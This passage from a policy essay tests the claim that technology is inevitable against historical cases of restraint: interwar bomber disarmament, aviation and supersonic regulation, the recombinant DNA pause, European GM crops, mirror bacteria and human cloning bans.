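Those talks were the disarmament conference of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. It opened in Geneva in February 1932 with some sixty governments attending. Many of the delegates, and much of the public at home, feared that in the next war fleets of bombers would go straight for the cities, break the people's morale and force a surrender within days or weeks. This theory was known as the knock-out blow. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes how writers such as Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves popularised it in Britain in the 1920s.

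Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative politician who stood in for the ailing prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". As Holman points out, in a less famous part of the same speech Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

The supporters of such plans had already accepted part of the inevitability argument. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi finds that they believed an international organisation could control aviation. They did not try to ban it, because they thought nobody could halt or reverse its spread. Their boldest proposals, which he summarises, would have given the League bombers and large airliners and left each country with only light aircraft.

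The planners kept extending their schemes from military flying to all flying because airliners could be turned into bombers. If every air force disbanded, the country with the most airliners would be the strongest in the air. One British committee designed a corporation called World Airways, which would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome and draw no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, who had been secretary to the president of the conference, proposed a League force of about a thousand aircraft. He wanted it to have fighters instead of bombers, a chief of staff from a small country such as Sweden, and bases where no great power could seize the planes. He estimated that it would cost a fifth of what Europe was spending on its air forces.

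At the conference, the French war minister, André Tardieu, was the first to make a proposal. The French plan called for an international police force and would have placed civil aviation and bombers at the League of Nations' disposal. His sincerity is doubtful. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference*, French Foreign Ministry papers support a contemporary's remark that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all".

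The British Cabinet considered stricter limits on aviation than the public knew. In May 1932 it asked the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, for a plan to abolish military aircraft and restrict civil flying. *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, a 1972 thesis by Scovill, uses government records to describe a secret meeting on 6 June between ministers and representatives of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire. The home secretary, Sir Herbert Samuel, passed on an estimate that in a war with France, London might be hit by 100 tons of bombs and suffer 5,000 casualties on the first day.

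Almost everyone saw the danger, and almost everyone had a reservation:

- Lord Londonderry, the air minister, had already warned that long negotiations would put the Royal Air Force (RAF) under a "kind of suspended death sentence".
- South Africa wanted to keep a squadron for internal policing.
- Canada doubted that international control of civil aviation was practical.
- Sir Samuel Hoare, who was responsible for India, pointed out that if Britain kept aircraft to police India, France would insist on keeping some in North Africa, from where they could quickly fly to Europe.

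Simon had insisted that the plan would work only as a whole, so each of these exceptions threatened all of it. A month later Baldwin offered the House of Commons a milder policy that would ban bombing outside limits still to be defined and restrict the number and weight of military aircraft. In the meantime President Hoover had proposed that every country scrap its bombers. Germany and the Soviet Union supported his proposal, while France and Japan strongly opposed it.

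On 23 July 1932 the conference resolved to absolutely prohibit air attacks on civilians. The delegates also agreed to abolish all bombing if they could first agree on how to limit military aircraft and prevent the misuse of civil ones, but they never did. Three months later the Spanish delegate, Madariaga (1932), noted in his *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that the experts had not agreed on which weapons were offensive. The conference's Air Commission had decided in June that any air armament could be used to attack. Madariaga warned that the ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless governments also restricted bombing.

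Britain tried again in March 1933 with a complete draft treaty, published as the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933). It would have limited Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States to 500 military aeroplanes each, and set a maximum unladen weight of three tons for most aeroplanes. A permanent commission would then have looked for a way to abolish military aircraft. Article 34 would have abolished bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions".

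The RAF was using bombers to control parts of Iraq and the Indian frontier, which was much cheaper than sending soldiers. The exception drew strong objections when the delegates debated it that May. Some asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy the fruits of civilisation when people nearer the capital could not, the Press Association reported in *Aerial Bombing*. In the House of Commons, one MP asked the government to drop the exception, while another asked it to stand firm, arguing that the alternative was ground warfare with heavier casualties (Hansard, 1933).

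The draft's treatment of Germany was a worse problem. The German delegation had left in the summer of 1932 because the other powers would not recognise Germany's right to equal arms, and it returned only when they promised to do so. Yet the British table of aircraft numbers did not include Germany, and the draft would have frozen any unlisted country at its position on 1 January 1933, which for Germany was officially zero. Hitler, who had become chancellor that January, took Germany out of the conference in October, and the talks faded out in 1934. Around that time, Time magazine reported that Britain had just sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, which the French embassy thought powerful enough for bombers.

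Scovill concludes that Londonderry, whom critics later blamed for the failure, was mainly saying in public what many others in the government believed. The deeper problem was that no country could safely give up bombers unless it could be sure its neighbours would not convert their airliners into bombers. Any force strong enough to guarantee that looked like the beginning of a world government, and J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, thought that Europe would have to federate first. This supports the conditional version of the inevitability claim, because several governments might have given up bombers if all the others had, but they had no way of checking and did not trust one another enough to disarm without it.

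Limits on military aviation had wide public support, at least in Britain, but still failed. More than 11 million people took part in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national vote run by volunteers and completed in June 1935, and over 80% of them favoured abolishing national military aircraft by international agreement. People who chose to answer may have been keener on disarmament than those who didn't, but the number in favour was still very large. Labour put international control of aviation in its election manifesto that year, and lost. In any case, the ballot came a year after the talks had collapsed, and British voters had no power over the governments in Berlin and Tokyo.

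Ministers had felt the pressure earlier. At the secret meeting in 1932, Lord Snowden predicted that training people for air raids would produce an immediate public demand to abolish military aviation. Samuel hoped that public opinion would persuade reluctant countries. Fear of bombing seems to have pushed the British government into making proposals, but it could not make other governments accept them. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), a chapter of his book, Zaidi argues that the plans reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and pride in British air power as well as fear.

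In September 1938, The Spectator judged in *The Bombing of Civilians* that new League proposals against bombing civilians had "little more than a melancholy academic interest". The Second World War began a year later, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. But the knock-out blow never came. London held out through months of raids, and the war showed that aircraft alone could not bring victory. Both those who wanted to abolish bombers and those who wanted more of them had overestimated what bombers could do.

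The idea of an international air force survived in the 1945 United Nations Charter as a promise that members would keep national air contingents ready for joint action. Countries were supposed to sign agreements to supply forces, but no such agreement has been concluded (Chesterman, *Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025). The internationalists had by then moved on to atomic energy.

### The rules that did take hold

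Governments found it much easier to agree on rules for flying in peacetime. In 1919, delegates from 33 nations met in Paris to decide the legal status of airspace. *Flying the World* (1994), a newsletter from the bank RBC, explains that treating an aeroplane like a train would have put it under the full law of every country it crossed, while treating it like a ship on the high seas would have given countries no say over what flew above them. The delegates gave each state sovereignty over its own airspace and agreed terms on which civil aircraft could pass through it.

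The Chicago Convention of December 1944 kept that principle and set up what became the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that writes common technical standards for member states to put into their own law. This was much less ambitious than World Airways. American internationalists, officials and the aviation industry had all wanted as little regulation as possible, according to *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, while in Britain international control had appealed partly as a way to hold back American airlines.

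Most safety rules work through certification. A manufacturer has to show a regulator that a new type of aircraft meets set standards before it can carry passengers, and pilots, mechanics and airlines need licences too. The United States began doing this in 1926 at the request of the industry, which could not attract customers because of frequent crashes. After the football coach Knute Rockne died in an airliner crash in 1931, public outcry also led the US government to start publishing the causes of accidents, which it had been keeping secret.

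Crash investigations helped make flying safer. After two British Comet jets broke up in the air in early 1954, engineers put a Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The fuselage split, showing that metal fatigue was the likely cause, and other manufacturers changed their designs. International rules now separate such investigations from efforts to assign blame, so that witnesses have less reason to hide information.

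Arnold Barnett (a different Barnett from the Mechanize founder) and Jan Reig Torra, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making flying about 39 times safer. Regulation explains only part of this improvement, because jet engines are more reliable than piston engines, and radar and flight simulators also helped. But certification and accident reports pushed every airline to adopt such improvements, including airlines that would have preferred to save the money.

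The regulatory system can also weaken. American regulators let Boeing do much of the checking of its 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted twenty months. Regulators could ground it because airlines had other planes to fly and each regulator controlled its own airspace.

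These safety rules did not require anyone to give up flying, and countries that adopted them did not fall behind. Airlines sold more tickets when passengers felt safe. The competitive pressure that had ruined the Geneva plans therefore encouraged safety.

### The supersonic airliner

Supersonic airliners fared differently from other aircraft. In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build one to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build together the year before. Boeing won the contract, and the government was to pay most of the development costs.

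The difficulty was the sonic boom, a sudden bang heard along a supersonic aircraft's whole route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, tested public reaction by having military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months, typically making eight booms a day. Thousands of residents complained. At the end, about a quarter told interviewers that they could not learn to live with the booms. The same share of people under flight paths nationwide would have been a large number of voters.

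William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. The league placed newspaper advertisements, supplied figures to journalists and encouraged people to write to Congress. By 1970 the Sierra Club and other environmental groups had joined the campaign and raised further objections about airport noise and damage to the upper atmosphere. The campaign also had allies who cared little about noise. Prominent economists who often disagreed with each other, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed subsidizing the plane. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a review for the White House, testified against it.

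On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner. The House of Representatives had voted the same way a few days earlier. In May the House voted to resume funding, but Boeing wanted far more money to restart the work, and the Senate refused. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. Several European governments had similar rules.

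Concorde entered service in January 1976. Its makers built twenty, and the fourteen that flew with airlines all flew for British Airways or Air France. It could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but had to slow down near the American coast. The last one retired in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

The protesters contributed to this outcome, but much of it was due to poor economics. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and used several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders mattered most, gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the FAA's ban and before that year's oil crisis made fuel far more expensive. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic plane but had not banned it, and no private investor took over.

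The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, is the closest thing to a control group because it faced no protest movement, hostile legislature or ban on flying over Soviet territory. It made 55 passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata over about seven months in 1977–78. The passenger service ended because the aircraft was unreliable and expensive to run.

Britain and France built Concorde even though its economics were just as bad as the American project's, partly because their treaty had no clause that let either one leave. So a government can have a supersonic airliner if it is willing to lose money. American senators were not willing, but three changed votes would have reversed the result, and the campaign probably made that difference. Without it, the United States would likely have flown prototypes and perhaps a small, loss-making fleet, but cheap supersonic travel would still have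 been a long way off.

Public opposition probably mattered more in later decades. Because the FAA's rule limited speed rather than noise, a company that developed a quiet supersonic aircraft would still have been unable to fly it at full speed from New York to Los Angeles, and so had little reason to try. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no boom had reached the ground. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to take steps to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise limit. The FAA has to change the rule through its own rule-making process, and the order gives it until June 2027 to issue a final noise standard. As of October 2026 no airline flies passengers faster than sound, over land or sea.

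### Why the airliner stalled and the bomber did not

Supporters of the inevitability claim can fairly say that nobody prevented flight and that attempts to restrain its military use failed. The supersonic airliner does not quite refute them. Barnett and colleagues would say that it had a good substitute, the ordinary jet, and that no country stood to lose a war by going without it, but a country without bombers in 1935 had reason to fear a neighbour that had them. Aviation as a whole supports their view that bans fail where people expect a quick military advantage. Such expectations can be wrong, though, and the bomber was less decisive than nearly everyone at Geneva believed.

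But the case counts against the absolute version of the inevitability argument. Engineers knew how to build a supersonic airliner and Boeing wanted to build one, yet for about half a century no airline flew at supersonic speed over the United States, partly because enough people had objected. The opponents also had advantages that the delegates at Geneva lacked. They needed to persuade only one legislature, which was paying for the plane, and one regulator, which controlled the airspace over the world's largest market. Other countries could still build supersonic airliners, but they needed American permission to fly them across the country.

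## Recombinant DNA and modified crops: a pause, then wide use

Governments, legislators and protesters tried to restrain aviation, but in molecular biology the scientists doing the work were the first to call for a halt.

DNA is the molecule that carries genes. Recombinant DNA is DNA from different sources, often different species, joined in a test tube. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with proteins called restriction enzymes. Many of these enzymes leave ends that stick to the matching ends of other DNA cut the same way. Biologists could therefore join a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copied the frog gene whenever it divided. If the gene coded for a useful protein, such as insulin, a vat of bacteria might one day produce it cheaply.

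Most biologists used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists feared that a modified strain might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from a cancer-causing virus. Some, including Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, also worried more broadly about breaching the natural barrier that mostly keeps species from mixing their genes.

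### The halt of 1974

In the summer of 1973, about 140 molecular biologists at a meeting in New Hampshire heard about the new method and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already dropped his own plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. According to TIME's 1977 article *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment.

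Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

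They also urged caution about putting any animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write rules, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

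Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt was easy to observe because it covered a small part of the field and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and whose help other laboratories wanted. They were also giving up their own experiments, unlike most people who signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

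The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, along with some lawyers and journalists. The lawyers warned the scientists that a technician who fell ill might sue the head of the laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk. The lowest of four safety levels required only that scientists wear laboratory coats, disinfect spills and not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. A few experiments were to be postponed, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The scientists wanted to begin with strict standards and change them as they learned more.

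They also agreed to make the bacteria themselves safer by breeding strains that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent more than a year developing a strain of *E. coli* that bile would kill and that needed nutrients missing from the gut. NIH certified it in December 1976.

### The NIH guidelines

NIH's new committee agreed on draft rules in December 1975. When its chairman telephoned the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, to tell him, Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing on them, according to his *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Many of the scientists resented the hearing, but Fredrickson thought open discussion was the only way to calm people down and prepare for the criticism that was bound to follow. He held it in February 1976 and then made some changes to the rules, most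 of them administrative.

The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one, while a P3 laboratory restricted entry and kept its air pressure low so that air leaked in rather than out. A P4 laboratory also had air locks and showers, and its waste was decontaminated. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, graded EK1 to EK3. The guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether.

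The guidelines were a condition of funding, not a law. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they paid for. Companies were free to ignore them, but Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most complied.

### The public joins in

By then the argument had become public. In June 1976 Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia biochemist whose findings had helped reveal the structure of DNA, wrote to Science of "the awesome irreversibility of what is being contemplated". Two months later the biochemist Liebe Cavalieri described possible catastrophes in the New York Times. He suggested that the Nobel Committee announce it would never give a prize for this kind of research, but Berg won one in 1980. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) retells both warnings as if they came before the 1974 halt. They came two years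 after it, so they can't have caused it, though they could still influence the rules.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1976), which he directed, compared the alarm to crying wolf in its annual report. Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". The Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis offered to drink recombinant DNA in public.

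The fiercest local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. A local weekly published an exposé, and the city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, held two hearings before overflowing audiences. On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by a group of radical scientists, complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers and that the moratorium did not stop research already under way. It called for a national halt to all experiments that combined genes from organisms that do not exchange them in nature.

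The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he chose no molecular biologists. The issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, he wrote, and it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He also rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He picked residents, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor.

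The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and worked much like a jury. It unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by another 90 days, and the council gave him 30. On 7 February the council adopted the rules 9 to 0, with Vellucci in favour.

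The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff from a written manual, test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any had survived in a worker's gut. Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the community. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. If NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, a new city committee would have to approve it.

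The moratorium lasted seven months and affected one city, but the residents settled a question that many scientists thought they could not understand. The rules did not drive the industry away. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council had called the board back in November 1980 to study commercial manufacture. The council passed a second ordinance the next year, and Biogen opened in Cambridge soon afterwards. The city is now one of the largest centres of biotechnology in the world.

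### How the rules loosened

Within six months of the guidelines' release, Fredrickson thought they needed revising. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection, who considered it very unlikely that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. A workshop in June 1977 brought the evidence together. But new rules did not take effect until January 1979, and the old ones were "practically frozen" for about thirty months.

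Public opposition was one reason for the long wait. Environmental campaigners demanded a say in every step of the revision, and the health secretary's staff reviewed the draft in detail. Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. In a separate lawsuit, opponents tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. Researchers planned to put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and see whether mice caught the virus. The government won that case in March 1978, and the experiment later showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

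In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, including at least one that would have halted it until the risk was assessed. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote in either chamber. The health department's public hearing on the revised guidelines in September 1978 had more effect. Late that year, it led the health secretary to add fourteen members, including six non-biologists, to the NIH advisory committee that oversaw the guidelines.

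After that the rules loosened quickly. NIH lowered its containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted research with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them binding on institutions with NIH funding. NIH still has guidelines, and researchers need a safety committee's approval for the more dangerous experiments.

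### How long the work was delayed

The test suggested earlier, a comparison with places that had no such rule, doesn't help much here, since the halt was worldwide and other countries wrote guidelines too. But the dates set some limits:

- Work with tumour viruses lost the most time. The 1976 guidelines allowed it only under conditions that few laboratories could meet, so the delay could have been as long as four and a half years, from July 1974 to January 1979.
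- Biologists who wanted to copy genes from mammals had to wait for weakened bacteria, which took 22 months from the Asilomar meeting. The real delay was probably shorter, because they were still working out how to isolate such genes.
- Experiments with bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature could go on with little more than good laboratory habits.

The halt and the guidelines delayed insulin, the first major product, by perhaps a few months, and a year at most. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, the year the guidelines were issued. A rival team at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, which the guidelines allowed only in a P4 laboratory. In September 1978 the team took its materials to a government laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech and its partners at the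 City of Hope hospital in California had instead built the gene from chemicals, which was subject to looser rules, and that same month they announced that their bacteria had made human insulin. American regulators approved it in October 1982.

Opponents argued in Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* that a longer delay would not matter, because the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. That was nearly true of insulin, since people with diabetes could already use insulin from pigs and cattle, but it was not true of growth hormone. Until 1985, doctors took growth hormone from the glands of dead people. That year they learned that some children treated with it had caught a fatal brain disease, and a version made by bacteria replaced it. If the bacterial version had come five years later, many children would have gone untreated or faced the same risk.

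### What the pause is evidence for

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some see proof that scientists can stop when they see a danger and that ordinary citizens can help write sensible rules. The Harvard Crimson called the Cambridge moratorium an important precedent for citizen control over science. Others see the pause as a brief delay before adoption, and Nautilus concludes that the doubters ended up on "the wrong side of history". The biologists never meant to give up the technique, the bills failed, and within seven years of the letter NIH had exempted most of the research.

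According to the same article, biologists have prevented the predicted disasters by being extremely careful. If so, the people who demanded that care were partly right. But later evidence suggests that nearly all the experiments were harmless anyway, in which case we can learn little from the fact that scientists resumed work about how they would have responded to a real danger. Nobody knows whether all laboratories would have followed the rules if the mice had fallen ill. Fredrickson recalled that by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after Asilomar, the voluntary agreements made there were already "losing their hold on the scientists".

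The case shows that competing researchers can stop together. Although insulin was valuable, the teams competing to produce it mostly kept to the rules. But the case is no evidence that they would have stopped for decades. The public influenced the procedure more than the science. Hearings, lawsuits and local votes put outsiders on the committees and probably kept strict rules in force for a year or two after most specialists no longer thought them necessary.

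### Modified crops in Europe

Resistance to recombinant DNA grew much stronger once the technology was used in food. American farmers began planting large areas of modified soybeans and maize in 1996. Most of these crops could survive a weedkiller or made their own insecticide. That year British supermarkets also began selling a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes, which was cheaper than the alternatives and sold well.

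European opinion then turned against modified food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of saying beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it damaged trust in assurances about food safety. Campaigners tore up test fields, newspapers wrote of "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

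The European Union (EU) approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, though it never passed a formal ban. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the EU had adopted the new rules and resumed approvals, mostly for imports.

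European farmers still planted very little. ISAAA, a non-profit group that promotes crop biotechnology, estimated the area under modified crops in 2019 as follows:

| Place | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| World | 190.4 |
| United States | 71.5 |
| Brazil | 52.8 |
| Argentina | 24.0 |
| Canada | 12.5 |
| European Union | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the European area was in Spain, and all of it was planted with a single type of insect-resistant maize. Since 2015, each EU country has been able to ban the cultivation of modified crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so.

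The Americas provide a comparison that the 1974 halt lacked. The same companies offered similar seeds on both sides of the Atlantic, and farmers who were free to buy them did so in large numbers. The opposition explains only part of the difference in planted area, because Europe grows little soya or cotton, and the insect that the modified maize resists is a serious pest in only some European regions. But Europe grows a lot of rapeseed and sugar beet, and nearly all of North America's crop of both is modified. Without the opposition, European farmers would almost certainly have planted millions of hectares of modified crops.

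The influence of public opinion is also easier to trace here than in most of the earlier cases. In a 2010 EU survey, opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no country had a majority in favour. The issue mattered to people, and they could act on their opinions every week when they shopped. Supermarkets did not want to lose customers, and ministers could block an approval without asking anyone to give up something they already had.

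Europeans kept genetically modified crops out of their fields, but not out of their food supply or the rest of the world. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya a year to feed its animals, most of it modified, and the meat and milk need no special label. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, would call this another case where a good substitute was available, and they would be right. Europe had plenty of ordinary seed, and going without modified maize did not expose it to military threat. Still, the European case shows that rich, technically capable countries can decline a profitable technology for almost three decades while their competitors use it, which is hard to reconcile with the absolute version of the inevitability argument.

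The EU is now relaxing its position on newer methods such as gene editing, which lets breeders make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the same law as older modified crops. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that treats many edited plants more leniently (*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from ordinary breeding go into category 1 and are exempt from most of the old requirements. Plants with more complex changes, and any edited to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, go into category 2 and remain under tighter control.

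Each country may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either kind, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The regulation will apply from 2028. Inf'OGM, a French group critical of modified crops, says it deregulates the vast majority of the new products. The regulation is a large concession, but the old law still applies to the crops that started the dispute, those with genes from unrelated species.

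### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now attempting restraint at a much earlier stage, with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but every known organism uses the same form of each to build its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If one escaped and found enough to eat, it could spread through people, animals and plants.

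On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page report on the danger, as described in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. The scientists do not believe anyone is now trying to make these bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

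Their call has had some effect. Scientists met to discuss the problem in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

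So far scientists have given up very little through this restraint. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The useful research is on single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs and which chemists can produce without a living cell. A mirror bacterium would bring its maker no obvious profit or military advantage, and anyone who released one would be in as much danger as everybody else. Berg's group, by contrast, asked colleagues to put off experiments they were ready to do.

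Legitimate research is bringing mirror bacteria closer. In March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. Scientists disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In Collingridge's terms, it is still early enough to control the technology easily, and the scientists think they already know enough about its effects to want to control it.

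The public has played almost no part in this, and most of the commitments are voluntary. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to begin work on laws and treaties now, because these take a long time. It also advises them not to count on being able to defend against mirror bacteria once they exist.

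## Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Human cloning is a difficult case for the inevitability argument, as Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize concede. Scientists first cloned an adult mammal almost thirty years ago, and a human clone, unlike a mirror bacterium, may already be feasible. Yet nobody has verified the birth of one. Gene-edited babies are a harder test of restraint, because one scientist has already made three and several companies want to make more.

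### Dolly and the bans

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that it had cloned a sheep. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's egg. They then fused the egg with a cell from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. The lamb, Dolly, was in effect the ewe's identical twin, born six years later. The team had fused 277 eggs with udder cells to get one live lamb.

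People immediately asked whether humans would be next. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a protocol against cloning human beings in January 1998. Japan passed a ban in 2000, Britain in 2001, and Canada and France in 2004, all with prison sentences. Wilmut himself opposed cloning people. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88% of Americans said human cloning was morally wrong and 7% said it was acceptable.

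A few people thought the alarm would pass. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an essay published in June 1997 that "fear of clones is just another form of racism". Karpf recalls the essay in *The myth of technological inevitability* and uses human cloning as an example of a future that people were told to get used to but that did not arrive.

The United States has never passed a federal law against cloning a person. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw all human cloning, but the Senate did not pass the bills because they also covered therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for its stem cells without starting a pregnancy. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission.

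The same disagreement also prevented an international treaty. In 2001 the United Nations began work on a convention against cloning people. Some governments would accept only a ban that included therapeutic cloning, while others wanted each country to decide whether to allow it. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration that asked members to prohibit all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (UN News, 2005) describes the declaration as non-binding and reports a vote of 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent.

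Only 44% of the members had voted for the declaration, but they were much closer to agreement on cloned babies. According to the United Nations press release, China and India said after voting against the declaration that they opposed reproductive cloning, the kind meant to produce a child. Singapore, which also voted against it, said there was still "unanimity that reproductive cloning should be banned". Britain blamed the failure to agree a convention on governments that would not let others permit therapeutic cloning. A treaty that banned only reproductive cloning could probably have passed.

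### How much of this was restraint

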